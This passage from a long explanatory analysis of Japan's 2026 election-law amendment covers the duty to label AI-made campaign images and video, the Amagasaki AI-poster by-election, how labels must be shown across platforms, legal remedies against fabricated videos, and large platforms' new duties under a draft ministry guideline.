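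Anyone who reshares the video on or after notification day is distributing it again and should label it. Otherwise, someone could post a fake the night before a five-day village campaign and leave it unlabelled until the vote.

### The Amagasaki posters

The labelling duty covers only online material, and a local by-election in November 2026 tested this most obvious limit. The by-election was in Amagasaki, a city of 460,000 people in Hyogo, the prefecture whose election for governor had caused much argument two years earlier. The campaign for mayor and one vacant city assembly seat opened on 8 November, and twelve people stood for the assembly seat, according to *Who Will Steer the City?* (Kim, 2026).

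Kobe Shimbun's *AI-Made? A Different Person in the Photo?* (2026) reported on 12 November that several posters on the official boards showed people who seemed to be AI-made. The city's election commission told the newspaper that at least one photograph was completely different from the candidate. Voters noticed and asked what the posters were for, since they are usually meant to show people a candidate's face.

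The commission eventually suspected AI in at least four posters. One showed a man with tattooed arms, and others showed handsome older men beside a short slogan. An official who had met one of the candidates, Hiroyoshi Hara, told Kansai TV that the man on Hara's poster was someone else.

All four candidates were connected to Hikoharu Konishi, a former member of the Hyogo prefectural assembly who has stood in elections around the country, and he or his secretary had submitted their registrations. He is not Hiroyuki Konishi, the upper house member. The commission asked him to have the candidates come to city hall or send copies of their identity documents so it could check their faces. He replied that he found the exchange unpleasant. Officials could do little more because, as News On Japan's *AI-Generated Election Posters Spark Controversy in Japan* explained, candidates generally don't have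 to appear in person when a representative registers them.

Kansai TV's reporters could not find the candidates either. On 14 November, the last day of campaigning, they came across Konishi giving a street speech for one of the four, Koichi Sato, who was absent. When they asked whether the poster showed Sato, Konishi told them it was AI and just an "image", a word Japanese advertisers use for purely illustrative pictures. He agreed that this was true of all four.

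#### What the poster rules allow

The commission had no power to order the posters removed. The Public Offices Election Act regulates a poster's size and requires it to identify the person responsible, but does not require a photograph of the candidate. An official told Kansai TV that the commission could not call a picture inappropriate and demand its removal, because of freedom of expression and political activity.

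The poster reform of 2025 did not help in deciding whether an image or video needs a label. Parliament passed it after obscene pictures and other unrelated material appeared on boards during the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. The new Article 144-4-2 forbids any content that lowers the dignity of a poster, including defamation, indecency and advertising, according to the internal affairs ministry's notice of 2 April 2025. The ministry's leaflet on the reform uses product advertising and obscene images to illustrate bad posters.

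A flattering portrait of a man who does not exist is none of these. One could still argue that it lowers the dignity of the poster, since the examples in the article are not a complete list. But Kobe Shimbun noted that the rule has no concrete standards. If an election commission invented its own during a seven-day campaign, it would be deciding for itself which candidates' posters to censor. Amagasaki's officials were probably right not to intervene, although the result was absurd.

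Public funds covered up to about 610,000 yen of each candidate's poster costs in this election. The head of Ono Planning Office pointed out that a supplier could claim nearly the full amount for a poster that had cost almost nothing to design. Konishi answered that payment was a matter between the candidates and their suppliers, and that the commission had checked and approved everything. All four candidates lost but won enough votes to get back their 300,000-yen deposits. Takuma Ohamazaki, an election consultant, told Kansai TV he suspected that they had made money overall, but the reports give no figures for what the posters cost or what anyone claimed.

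#### From paper to screen

The by-election took place before the labelling duty applies, but the posters would not have needed a label anyway, because they were on paper. The same four posters could go up in the unified local elections of April 2027, and an election commission would be in no better position to object.

From March 2027, a campaign will have to label a poster with a realistic AI-made face once it puts the poster online. The 2013 guideline allows people to publish poster images on websites without the limits on size and number that apply to paper. The exception to labeling requires that there be no risk of a mistake, which would be hard for the campaign to argue here. One Amagasaki resident told Kansai TV that the picture was obviously artificial, but other voters were unsure whether they were looking at the candidate.

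A supporter who photographs the poster board and posts the picture should add a label, even though the photograph itself was not made or altered with AI. The article applies to material that contains an AI-made image, and the face on the poster is one. Viewers are also as likely to take it for the candidate's real face in the photograph as on the poster. However, a court could accept the argument that the only image in the post is an ordinary photograph of a street.

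A voter who posts the same photograph to complain about it may also have to label it. If the post is a general comment about AI in politics, it is neither election campaigning nor negative campaigning and needs no label. If it urges people not to vote for the man on the poster, it is at least negative campaigning, and a caption making clear that the face is AI-made would probably satisfy the labelling duty.

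## Showing the label

When a campaign picture or video needs a label, the Act requires the distributor to make sure that the use of AI is "correctly displayed" on the screen of the recipient's device. The enacted text does not specify the label's wording, size, position or language. It also leaves open how long a notice must stay up during a video, and whether a caption or a platform's own tag is enough.

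Jiji Press reported that the parties' agreement of May 2026 included the wording "AI-created", but the phrase does not appear in the Act. It would have been a poor fit for real photographs altered with AI.

Experts in one of the internal affairs ministry's study groups have pointed out that the article does not specify how to show the label, according to *Draft Guideline on Election Disinformation Recommends Measures to Major Social Media* (Kanehiro Akinai, 2026). Kazunori Kawamura of Takushoku University, who sits on a ministry study group, suggested to J-CAST News in June that the bill was so short on detail because a longer debate would have taken time, with local elections approaching, and could have led back to the allegations about the prime minister's videos. He was talking about the duties of platforms, but the parties wrote the labelling duty under the same pressure.

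The ministry's draft guideline of 23 October 2026 offers little help to people who post. Akinai reports that it recommends that designated platforms give users an easy way to show that they used AI, but lets each company choose its own measures. Campaigns therefore have to rely mainly on the text of the Act.

### What "correctly displayed" probably means

The notice has to be visible on the screen. A spoken announcement that a video uses AI does not meet the standard. Provenance data stored in the file is not enough either, unless the recipient's app shows it.

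The notice can probably appear outside the picture. The ministry's comparison of the old and new texts shows that the old rule for campaign email required senders to display certain facts on the message itself, including the recipient's right to refuse further messages. The labelling and contact-address duties refer instead to the recipient's screen. An account name can satisfy the contact-address duty even though the platform places it beside the post, so a caption or a platform's tag should also satisfy the labelling duty if people see it together with the picture.

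A caption that people have to tap to open is riskier. Article 142-5 requires the notice to be displayed, while Article 142-3, which lets campaign posts stay online on polling day, refers to leaving material in a state where a screen *can* display it. A notice hidden behind a "more" button fits the wording of Article 142-3 better than that of Article 142-5. A court might be lenient, since people don't expect a long web page to show everything at once. A campaign can avoid the issue by putting the notice in the first few words of the caption.

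"Correctly" must at least mean that the notice is true. If a campaign adds extra supporters to a real photograph of a rally, "altered with AI" is accurate, while "AI-made" suggests that the rally never happened. California requires political committees to use one phrase for both situations, "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. A Japanese campaign could also use one phrase for both, but voters learn more from a more specific label.

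The notice should also make clear which picture it refers to. If a post contains ten photographs and AI made one of them, viewers can't tell which one from "includes AI images", but they can from "Photo 3 was made with AI".

It is less certain that a correct label must be easy to read. In March 2026, an official Republican account in the United States posted an 85-second advertisement with an AI copy of the face and voice of James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. According to Asa Okada's *The Midterms, Media and AI* (2026), the words "AI GENERATED" appeared small and faint at the lower right of the screen. The post introduced the video as "James Talarico, in his own words".

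That label was accurate and appeared on the screen, but many viewers would have missed it, and the text of the post encouraged them to think they were watching the man himself. Article 142-5 does not mention legibility, but a Japanese court would have good reason to find the label inadequate, because a notice that an ordinary viewer is unlikely to see has barely been displayed.

An English label such as "AI GENERATED" may also be unclear to some voters in Japan. Most know the letters "AI", but some may not know the word "generated". Short Japanese phrases such as AIで作成 ("made with AI") and AIで加工 ("altered with AI") are clearer and take up little space.

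A notice shown only in a video's opening seconds is a weak choice, because anyone who joins a live stream halfway through or sees only a later clip will miss it. The careful reading of the requirement is that the notice must be visible whenever the AI footage is.

Israel's election committee requires a label that takes up at least 5% of the height of the content and stays visible throughout a video, as reported in Israel National News' *Central Elections Committee* (2026). This is a useful rule of thumb, but the size of the label depends on the shape of the video. On a phone with a screen 7 centimetres wide, a vertical video is about 12 centimetres high, so the smallest label allowed would be about 6 millimetres high. A widescreen video on the same phone, held upright, is only about 4 centimetres high, so the label could be as small as 2 millimetres, which many people would struggle to read.

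### Utah's prescribed wording

Utah settled several of these questions by statute. Section 20A-11-1104 of the Utah Code, *Disclosure of synthetic media* (2024), has been in force since 1 May 2024 and sets out the exact words for campaigns to use.

| Material | Required words |
|---|---|
| Video with AI-made pictures only | "This video content generated by AI" |
| Still image | "This image generated by AI" |
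| Video with AI-made sound only | "This audio content generated by AI" |
| AI-made pictures and sound together | "This content generated by AI" |
| Sound recording | "Contains content generated by AI", spoken at the beginning and end |

The label's words must be legible and stay on screen throughout each portion that contains AI-made material. The third row covers real footage with a cloned voice on the soundtrack, a case that Japan's article leaves unclear.

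Anyone who creates or sponsors such material and publishes it online must also embed provenance data that reveals tampering. The data must identify the original author and anyone who later edited the file, and disclose any use of generative AI in the file's substantive content. If someone sues over a breach, the court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation.

The fixed wording helps volunteers, who can copy the sentence and know it is correct. It also makes breaches easier to prove. But the Utah Code requires only that the label be "legible" and sets no minimum size, position or contrast, so a campaign could still argue for a small label in a corner. "This image generated by AI" would also be misleading on a real photograph with one altered face, though the rule may not cover that photograph, because Utah's definition is limited to material that generative AI "substantially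 produced".

Utah also regulates far fewer people. Its rule applies only to messages paid for by a campaign committee, political action committee or party, or with a political contribution. Unlike Japan's, it doesn't cover an unpaid supporter who makes and posts a fake. During Utah's 2024 race for governor, a fake video on social media showed Governor Spencer Cox admitting to forging signatures. State lawmakers now plan further rules for their 2027 session, according to KUER's *It's too late for the midterms, but Utah lawmakers want AI out* (2026).

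Utah's rule on duration is worth following in Japanese campaigns, though they don't need to copy its wording. The rule requires the label while AI-made footage is on screen, but not during real footage.

### Text in the picture, a caption or a platform's tag

A campaign has three practical ways to show the label. It can put text on the image or video itself, write a caption, or use the platform's disclosure setting, which makes the platform add its own tag.

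| Method | If someone downloads and reposts the file | If someone shares the post within the service | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the picture | Stays, unless they crop it out | Stays | Hard to correct after posting |
| Caption | Disappears | Usually stays, but the app may shorten it | Separate from the picture |
| Platform's tag | Usually disappears | Usually stays | The platform decides where and how to show it |

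Text in the picture is the only labelling method that a campaign fully controls, and the only one that normally stays with the file when people share it. Viewers may still not see it, because video apps place buttons and captions over the edges of the picture, especially at the bottom and on the right, and these can cover a label. Profile pages and previews often crop tall videos to a roughly square shape, which can cut the label off. Someone who wants to deceive voters can also crop the label out or cover it with a sticker.

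A label nearer the middle is harder to remove but spoils the picture, which matters to a candidate paying for an attractive video. The campaign also has to get the label's text right the first time, because services generally do not let users replace the video in an existing post. To correct a mistake, the campaign has to delete the post and upload a new one, losing the original's views and comments.

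Captions are easy to write and, on many services, to correct. They also have room for a fuller explanation, such as which seconds of a video are AI-made and why. But the app controls how much of a caption is shown, so a notice at the end of a long one may be hidden until the viewer taps to expand it. A notice among the hashtags is easy to miss. If someone saves the video and posts it again, the new post doesn't include the original caption.

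When someone pastes a link into a messaging app, the app often shows a cover image and a title but not the full caption. If AI made the cover image, the recipient sees a realistic AI image before opening the link and may not see the label. The campaign should use a real photograph as the cover image, or put the label on the cover image too.

The platform's tag has some advantages over both. The service can show it in the viewer's language and in a familiar place, and voters may trust it more than a sentence from a campaign. But viewers can't tell from a tag for the whole video which part AI made. The tag may also look different in a browser than in the app, or not appear when another website embeds the video. Someone who has turned on the switch should therefore check that a tag appears.

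Putting the label in the picture as text and also in a caption or tag takes very little extra work. The text stays in the picture when someone downloads it, and the caption or tag helps when the text is too small to read.

### Disclosure tools on the main services

The large services built their disclosure tools for their own worldwide rules, which do not match Japan's. The services also change their menus often, so instructions written for one election may be out of date by the next.

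In March 2024, YouTube began asking uploaders whether their videos contain altered or synthetic content. Uploaders have to disclose realistic material that viewers could easily mistake for a real person, place or event, which is close to the test in Article 142-5. For most subjects, YouTube put the label in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. For sensitive subjects, including elections, it said it would also put a more prominent label on the video player. A local campaign video might not get the prominent label, and a label only in the expanded description has the same legal weakness as a hidden caption.

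Since 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has required users to disclose realistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they made or altered digitally. In September 2024 it moved its "AI info" label into the post's menu for material that AI tools had only edited. In Japan, an edited photograph can need a label on the viewer's screen even if Meta's label is in the menu, so the campaign should also write its own notice.

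TikTok added a switch for AI-generated content in 2023 and requires users to label realistic AI-made images, video and audio. The switch puts a tag on the post showing that the creator labelled it. Because it covers both still images and video, it matches the Japanese duty better than Meta's requirement does.

On X and LINE, a campaign should plan as if there were no switch for labelling AI content. On X, the start of a post is a good place for the notice. Campaigns need to take more care on LINE, because a video and its explanatory text arrive as separate messages, and someone can forward the video without the text.

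### A 30-second video on three services

Suppose a candidate for mayor makes a 30-second vertical video about flood defences for the campaign that opens on 18 April 2027. From 0:12 to 0:16, it shows a realistic AI-made scene of the local shopping street under water. The other 26 seconds are real footage. The candidate's team will post the video on YouTube and X and send it to a supporters' group on LINE.

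The editor keeps the words AIで作成した映像 ("footage made with AI") on screen for all four seconds of the flood scene. Japanese film subtitles traditionally allow about four characters a second, so viewers need a little over two seconds to read these nine characters. A longer explanation would be hard to read before the scene ends.

The video is 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high. Letters 96 pixels high meet Israel's 5% figure, and the phrase is then about 770 pixels wide, which fits across the picture. If an app crops the video to a central square, it removes 420 pixels from both the top and the bottom. The editor therefore places the words about 500 pixels from the top, where the crop doesn't remove them and the buttons lower down don't cover them. White letters on a dark band remain readable against the water.

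Showing the label for four seconds is more accurate than leaving it up for all 30, which would make the real footage look artificial. An opponent could then take a real shot of the candidate speaking and use the campaign's own label to call it fake. Furuta warned after the American midterm elections of November 2026 that as fakes multiply, people start to suspect real photographs too.

When the campaign uploads the video to YouTube, it discloses the AI footage and chooses a real shot of the candidate as the thumbnail. It begins the description by stating that AI made the flood scene from 0:12 to 0:16. If the campaign embeds the video on its own website, it prints the same statement beside the player.

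On X, it puts that sentence at the start of the post, before the appeal for votes. People who repost it will normally pass on the words too. On LINE, it sends the sentence just before the video, but once members begin forwarding the video, it relies on the text in the picture. All three versions must also show how to contact the distributor, which is a separate duty.

Before telling supporters about the video, a staff member opens each version on a phone that doesn't belong to the campaign, and then in a browser. This is the most direct way to check the label, because the legal standard concerns what recipients see on their screens. Saved screenshots would help the campaign answer a complaint, especially if a platform has since changed its tags.

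A supporter may then cut a six-second clip around the flood scene and post it elsewhere. The clip no longer has the caption or YouTube's tag, but the label still appears during the four seconds that require it. If the supporter zooms in on the water until the label is out of the frame, they have to add a new one.

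## What can be done about unlabelled or false material

Rival campaigns or anonymous accounts may not label their material. Because a missing label carries no penalty, the stronger remedies depend on what else is wrong with the material, such as a false claim about a candidate or damage to someone's reputation.

### No offence for a missing label

The Public Offices Election Act sets out duties and penalties in separate articles, and breaking a duty is an offence only if a penalty article refers to it. Most penalties for breaking the campaign rules are in Articles 243 and 244. The ministry's comparison of the old and new texts shows three deletions from those articles and no additions.

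| Offence deleted by the 2026 amendment | Old maximum |
|---|---|
| Sending campaign email to people who had not agreed to it, or who had refused it | Two years' imprisonment or a fine of 500,000 yen |
| Leaving the required details off a campaign email | One year's imprisonment or a fine of 300,000 yen |
| Leaving the sender's name and address off an email attacking a candidate | One year's imprisonment or a fine of 300,000 yen |

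A prosecutor probably can't use the general offence of distributing campaign material unlawfully against someone who omits the label, because Article 142-3 permits people to distribute such material online whether or not it is labelled. The duty to give a contact address on websites has worked the same way since 2013, with no penalty of its own.

A missing label is also unlikely to overturn an election result, because Japanese courts annul elections mainly for mistakes by the officials who run them.

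The labelling duty can still support a complaint to a platform. Designated platforms have a new duty to reduce harm to fair elections, which covers information that breaks the law and arguably includes unlabelled AI videos. A complaint that cites Article 142-5 therefore gives the platform a reason to act without first deciding whether the video's message is true.

The law does not directly oblige platforms to delete individual posts, according to Hiromasa Nakano of the Centrist Reform Alliance, one of the bill's sponsors (Business and Human Rights Centre, *Japan*, 2026, summarising a *Nikkei* article). His examples of suitable measures were stopping payments for content that breaks a platform's own terms, giving priority to reliable sources such as official websites, and showing users a warning. A warning that a video is AI-made would largely make up for the missing label.

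Election officials can point out a breach and ask the person to correct it, but the amendment gives them no power to order a label or take a video down. The ministry's summary of the law doesn't mention a procedure for warnings either. Officials in Amagasaki were reluctant to object to AI-made posters that broke no rule. They would have a stronger case against an unlabelled online video, because they could cite a breach. A candidate or party would probably comply to avoid bad publicity, but an anonymous account could ignore the request.

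The missing label can also serve as evidence. Leaving a legally required label off a realistic AI video of a rival suggests that the maker wanted viewers to think it was real. That matters for several older offences, where the accused's knowledge or purpose decides the case.

### Offences that cover false material

Lying about a candidate was a crime long before the 2026 amendment. The table gives the main offences and their current maximum penalties.

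| Offence | What it covers | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods to defeat a candidate (Election Act, Article 235, paragraph 2) | False or distorted statements about a candidate or someone planning to stand | Four years or 1,000,000 yen |
| Falsehoods to elect a candidate (Article 235, paragraph 1) | False statements about a candidate's status, job, career, party or endorsements | Two years or 300,000 yen |
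| Obstructing the freedom of elections (Article 225) | Violence, threats, disrupting speeches, and fraud or other improper methods | Four years or 1,000,000 yen |
| Using a false identity (Article 235-5) | Communicating online under a false name or status to affect who wins | Two years or 300,000 yen |
| Defamation (Penal Code, Article 230) | Publicly alleging facts that damage someone's reputation | Three years or 500,000 yen |
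| Insult (Penal Code, Article 231) | Publicly insulting someone without alleging facts | One year or 300,000 yen |

A person convicted under Article 225 or 235 normally also loses the right to vote and to stand for office for several years. A winning candidate who commits one of these offences in the election loses the seat.

Article 235, paragraph 2, is the obvious provision to use against a fake that shows a candidate committing a crime. In a leaflet on election offences, the ministry confirms that the provision covers social media and urges people to check whether information is true before posting or spreading it. The provision also protects people who plan to stand but have not yet registered, so a lie posted a month before the campaign can be an offence, though it is unclear whether the new user duty in Article 142-7 applies to such a post.

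However, the Supreme Court (1963) held that convicting someone of publishing falsehoods about a candidate requires proof that the statement was false and that the accused knew it was false. In that case, a lower court had found the accused guilty of defamation because he had not proved his claims true, and reasoned that he must therefore also be guilty of the election offence. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning but upheld the conviction because the evidence at trial had established the offence.

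That decision predates the internet, but it suggests how a case about an AI video might go. A person who generates footage of a candidate accepting a bribe knows that the scene is invented, so knowledge is easy to prove once the police have found them. A voter who shares the footage believing it is real has not committed the offence, but may still have breached the labelling duty.

The paragraph on falsehoods that help a candidate is narrow. It would cover an AI video that falsely shows a famous actor endorsing someone. It probably would not cover a video of an invented crowd cheering the prime minister, because the video doesn't misstate her career or party, or show support from any particular person or group. For flattering fakes of this kind, the labelling duty and the ban on distorting facts, which carries no penalty, may be the only election rules that apply.

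Article 225 is mainly about violence and disruption, but its reference to fraud could also apply to online material. For example, an AI video might show an election official announcing that the vote has moved to Monday. The video would defame nobody and make no claim about a candidate, but it could stop people from voting.

### Defamation and civil claims

Defamation is easier for prosecutors to prove than the election offence, because under the Penal Code the accused must prove that a damaging claim about a candidate is true to escape punishment. The accused cannot do this if the claim is a fabricated confession. Prosecutors can bring a defamation case only if the victim files a complaint, so a candidate has to decide whether a trial is worth drawing more attention to the claim.

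A candidate can also sue for damages, but must show that the post lowered their standing in society. The lawyer Ryoji Mori explains the usual defence in *Online Campaigning and the Provider Liability Act in Practice* (2013), a set of slides for internet companies. The defendant must show that the post concerned a matter of public interest, that they published it for the public's benefit, and that it was true or they had good reason to believe it. Mori notes that even facts about a candidate's private life often count as matters of public interest, and that a defendant who wanted to attack the candidate can still use this defence. The outcome therefore often depends on whether the defendant made a serious effort to check the facts.

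Defamation law is poorly suited to fakes that embarrass a candidate without alleging anything disgraceful, such as the videos of Centrist politicians dancing. A claim based on the candidate's right to control the use of their likeness may work better. The internal affairs ministry's guideline on Article 26 of the Platform Act (2025) lists this right, along with reputation and privacy, among those whose infringement can oblige a platform to stop a post. But politicians have to tolerate a lot of parody, so the outcome of such a claim is hard to predict.

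Before suing an anonymous poster, the candidate has to find out who they are. The Platform Act provides a court procedure for this, but it generally takes longer than a campaign. The candidate can also ask a court for an urgent order against the post. Courts are cautious about granting one because speech about candidates has strong constitutional protection. The Supreme Court set the test in a 1986 case about a magazine article attacking a man who planned to run for governor of Hokkaido. Judges may ban such speech in advance only if it is clearly untrue or clearly does not serve the public, and if it also threatens serious damage that would be very hard to repair. A fabricated bribery video could well meet this test if the candidate can quickly prove that it is fabricated.

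### How a candidate can get a post removed

When a candidate complains about a post, the platform may face a lawsuit from the candidate if it leaves up a defamatory post, or from the author if it deletes a lawful one. Mori points out that the platform usually doesn't know whether the claim is true.

The special rule for candidates, in Article 4 of the Platform Act, reduces this risk during campaigns. If the author doesn't object within two days, instead of the usual seven, the service can remove the post without owing damages. The 2025 handbook for service providers sets out the steps:

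1. The candidate, or a party that has nominated candidates, identifies the post and explains how it damages their reputation. They also state that it is campaign material or negative campaigning.
2. The service checks the applicant's identity. It can accept an emailed copy of an official document if the name and address match the published list of candidates, and it can ask the election commission to confirm the candidacy.
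3. The service checks that someone distributed the post between notification day and the day before the vote.
4. It forwards the complaint to the author, who has until the end of the second day after the message arrives. If it arrives on 1 March, the deadline is the end of 3 March.

The procedure is quick because the service does not have to decide whether the post is defamatory, and the candidate has to explain the damage but doesn't have to prove at this stage that the claim is false. However, the author only has to object for the service to lose this protection. The service can still remove the post under the general rules, but must then judge for itself whether the complaint is justified.

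The procedure covers defamation but not privacy or copyright, and it applies only to material open to the public, so it doesn't help with private email. A post that went up before notification day doesn't qualify just by staying online, but it does if the author updates it during the campaign. A new post that quotes it can also qualify. Even when every condition is met, the service may remove the post but does not have to.

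The service can skip the wait if the post also lacks the required contact address, but it has to check this itself, for example by looking at the page or sending a test message. This exception rarely applies on social media, because the handbook accepts an account name as a contact address and nearly every post shows one.

The Diet did not extend the faster removal route to posts that lack an AI label. Article 4 of the Platform Act used to cite the contact-address duty for negative campaigning as Article 142-5, a number that now belongs to the labelling duty. The amending act updates the reference to Article 142-4. Someone who uses an old copy of the Platform Act, or the model forms in the 2025 handbook, could easily and wrongly conclude that a missing AI label now allows immediate removal.

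A platform whose terms of service require labels on realistic AI content can still remove an unlabelled video under those terms, even if Article 4 does not cover the video. The handbook includes a model message warning authors that the company may take separate action under its contract with them.

### A fabricated video five days before the vote

Suppose a city elects its mayor on Sunday 25 April 2027. On Tuesday 20 April, two days after the campaign opens, an anonymous account on a large platform posts a realistic, unlabelled AI video of a candidate accepting an envelope of cash.

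| Who can act | Ground | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, on its own decision | Its terms of service on deceptive or unlabelled AI content | Within hours, if it chooses |
| The platform, at the candidate's request | Defamation, under Article 4 of the Platform Act | From Friday 23 April, if the author does not object |
| The election commission | Missing label | It can ask for a label the same day, but cannot order one |
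| The police | Article 235, or defamation if the candidate complains | Possibly a warning within days; a trial only after the vote |
| A court | Defamation | An urgent order is possible, but may come after the vote |
| The candidate and supporters | Their own right to campaign | Immediately, until Saturday night |

The candidate's team should first save the video, its address and the time of posting, since the account may disappear. It should then complain to the platform under the terms of service and make an Article 4 request at the same time. The complaint could succeed within hours, and the request starts the two-day period in case it doesn't.

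A delay in contacting the author also delays removal. If the platform contacts the author on Tuesday, the author has until the end of Thursday to object, and the platform can remove the video on Friday. If checking the candidate's identity delays that contact until Thursday, the author has until the end of Saturday, and the video may stay up until polling day. A candidate can save time by preparing identity documents and the name of a contact at the election commission before the campaign begins.

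The author may also object on Wednesday with a one-line message. The platform then has to decide for itself, so the candidate should already have sent evidence that the scene never happened, such as records showing that the candidate was somewhere else or the original footage that the background came from. The candidate can also cite the missing label as an additional breach, but the platform still needs some reason to believe that AI made the video.

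While a false video is still online, the candidate can publish a denial, and the amended rules let any adult supporter who is allowed to campaign email the denial to friends. This may reach more voters than a later removal of the video would, but it may also tell some of them about the video for the first time.

A candidate's denial of a fake video should go out by Saturday night, before the ban on new campaign material begins. Purely negative campaigning is still allowed on polling day, so someone could post another copy of the fake on Sunday morning, when the candidate is much less free to respond. Simply stating that the video is false may not count as campaigning, but adding an appeal for votes would break the law.

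### The argument over enforcement

Most press criticism of the law has concerned the lack of penalties for platforms. A Japan Today report on the law's passage, reposted by ANKASAM as *Japan OKs rules on social media in elections to maintain fairness*, questioned whether the measures would work if companies are not punished for ignoring them. Hürriyet Daily News described similar doubts in the Japanese press and contrasted the law with the EU's power to fine platforms. If *Nikkei* was right that Japan wanted to avoid friction with Washington, the rule may be weak as much for diplomatic reasons as for reasons of principle.

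The sponsors defended the lack of penalties as a way to protect free expression. Ichiro Aisawa of the LDP said the bill gave the greatest possible weight to that constitutional right and so left the choice of measures to platforms, with no penalties or administrative sanctions. This argument is stronger against punishing companies for leaving falsehoods online, which could encourage them to delete lawful posts to be safe, than against a small fine for a campaign that omits a label.

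Yoshimasa Hayashi, then internal affairs minister, gave a fuller defence in an interview with Toyo Keizai published on 9 September 2026. Asked whether a yearly report by platforms could deter anything during a campaign, he conceded that campaigns are very short and that responding in time is difficult. But he said that freedom of expression and of political activity make it hard for the government to declare a claim misinformation, even when it is plainly a lie. He recalled that Japan's Home Ministry had interfered in elections before the war, and said such interference would be unacceptable today.

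Hayashi is right to be wary of ministers ruling on the truth of campaign claims. But courts already decide whether claims about candidates are false in cases under Article 235, and Japan accepts this. A penalty for missing labels would require a narrower judgment, since a court would have to decide whether AI made a realistic picture but not whether the picture's political message was true. Hayashi's argument therefore supports keeping the government out of disputes over truth, but it doesn't rule out a modest fine imposed by courts.

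A fine for omitting the label would give professional campaigns a clear reason to check their material, and a missing label would be easier to prove than a deliberate lie. But the fine would come long after the vote and would do little against an anonymous account. The people who make the worst fakes already risk up to four years in prison under Article 235, so adding a fine would probably not deter them.

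The Japanese government is willing to use penalties elsewhere in AI policy. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would add penalties to the general AI law of 2025, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, but the report mentions no penalty for unlabelled election material.

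Faster removal would help a candidate facing a fake in the last week of a campaign more than a fine would. The Diet could have let platforms remove defamatory posts that lack an AI label as quickly as those that lack a contact address. Such a rule would be harder to apply, because a platform can see that an address is missing but may not be able to tell whether AI made or altered a video, and therefore whether the video needed a label.

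## What the large platforms must do

A candidate targeted by a fake video in the last days of a campaign depends mostly on the platform that carries it. From 1 March 2027, new Article 27-2 of the Platform Act will require the largest services to reduce the harm that such material does to fair elections. Each company will choose its own measures, and the law sets no penalty for choosing poor ones or doing little. But each company must publish a yearly report on what it did, and the government can enforce this reporting requirement with fines.

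### Which platforms have the duty

The duty applies to designated platforms. There are thirteen:

| Designated in | Operators |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Google, LY Corporation (which runs LINE and Yahoo! Japan), Meta, TikTok, X |
| May 2025 | Dwango, Pinterest, CyberAgent, Shonan Seibu Home |
| August 2026 | The operators of pixiv, note, Girls Channel and Sukikirai.com |

The internal affairs ministry raised the number of large platforms from nine to thirteen on 31 August, according to INTERNET Watch's *Ministry Adds pixiv, note and Others to the Large Platforms* (2026). Daisuke Furuta of the Japan Fact-check Center also counts thirteen in his newsletter, *Does Regulating Social Media Work? Who Checks?* (2026). Some reports still give the number as nine. Kanehiro Akinai's *Draft Guideline on Election Disinformation Recommends Measures to Major Social Media* (2026), published on 25 October,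 lists only the companies in the first two rows and cites the ministry's website.

The four newcomers are Japanese services. People post illustrations on pixiv and essays on note, while Girls Channel is an anonymous forum and Sukikirai.com lets people vote on which celebrities they like. A service has to be large to qualify. One test in the rules the ministry published in March 2025 is an average of 10 million people posting each month. Sukikirai.com presumably qualified under another test.

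The 2026 amendment also gives the minister a new reason to designate a service. Under the old Article 20, the minister could designate a service only if it was particularly necessary to speed up the removal of posts that infringe people's rights and to make removals more transparent. The ministry's comparison of the old and new texts shows that the need for other measures in the same chapter, including the election duty, now counts too. The minister could therefore designate a large enough service because of its role in elections.

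A video app that becomes popular a month before a vote has no duty until the minister designates it. In the draft guideline, the ministry merely hopes that other services will follow the same advice.

The Platform Act covers only communications open to the public, so Article 27-2 does not apply to private messages. A supporter who sends a realistic AI picture of a candidate to a private LINE group has to label it, but LY Corporation, which runs LINE, has no duty to act.

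### What the duty covers

Article 27-2 lists illegal information, false information and distorted facts, followed by "other information liable to harm the fairness of elections". The Japanese for "other" here, *sono ta no*, normally marks the items before it as examples of what follows. An illegal or false post is therefore probably covered only if it is also liable to harm the fairness of an election, since otherwise the duty would extend to unrelated material such as pirated films.

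The duty applies only to elections held under the Public Offices Election Act, so party leadership races fall outside it.

Within those elections, the platforms' duty is much wider than the duty to label. It applies whether or not AI was used, so it covers old footage passed off as new and speeches cut misleadingly by hand. It covers text and pictures as well as sound, including a cloned voice confessing to a crime. It also has no start date, so a platform must deal with the harm a false attack video may do even if the video is posted the evening before notification day, when it needs no label.

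Article 27-2 concerns the effect of the information on the election, not the poster's motive. The platforms' duty therefore covers fakes that people post only to earn money from views, even though the labelling duty may not cover them.

The article requires large platforms to take "necessary measures" that suit the nature of their service, but does not define them. The measures are meant to reduce the bad effects of information in circulation, without necessarily stopping it from circulating. For example, a platform could show a warning, recommend the post to fewer people or stop paying its author.

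### The draft guideline of 23 October

The second paragraph of Article 27-2 requires the minister to write a guideline on how to carry out these measures properly and effectively. The ministry published a draft on 23 October 2026 and invited comments from 24 October to 24 November. It planned to finalize the text after considering the comments, and the guideline is due to take effect with the law on 1 March 2027.

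The final guideline may differ from the draft, and the minister must publish it without delay. Its Japanese title is 選挙の公正に対する悪影響を軽減するための措置の適切かつ有効な実施に関する指針, roughly "guideline on the proper and effective implementation of measures to reduce adverse effects on the fairness of elections".

The draft recommends nine kinds of measure, which Akinai sets out in detail:

| Kind of measure | What the ministry recommends |
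|---|---|
| Staffing | Strengthen the teams that handle problems before, during and after an election, including by hiring legal experts |
| Removal | Delete posts or suspend accounts under the terms of service, after a report from a user or the platform's own detection |
| Payments to users | Vet who can earn money, show which accounts do, rethink payment by views, and stop payments |
| AI-generated content | Set rules for its use, give users a way to label it, detect it and warn viewers |
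| Information about the poster | Show whether the platform has checked the person's identity, and which country or region they post from |
| Ranking | Give prominence to official information from public bodies, candidates and parties, show false information lower down, and add warnings to posts that fact-checkers rate as probably false |
| Artificial spreading | Detect mass posting by programs or large numbers of devices, and act against the accounts and posts |
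| Cooperation | Share information with election authorities and fact-checkers, and open a contact desk for candidates and parties |
| Analysis | Study the situation scientifically with academics and research organisations, and act on the results |

No company has to adopt all nine measures, and some would make little sense on certain services. For example, a badge showing that a platform has checked a user's identity suits X better than an anonymous forum, and payment by views matters a lot on YouTube but is irrelevant to sites that don't pay their users.

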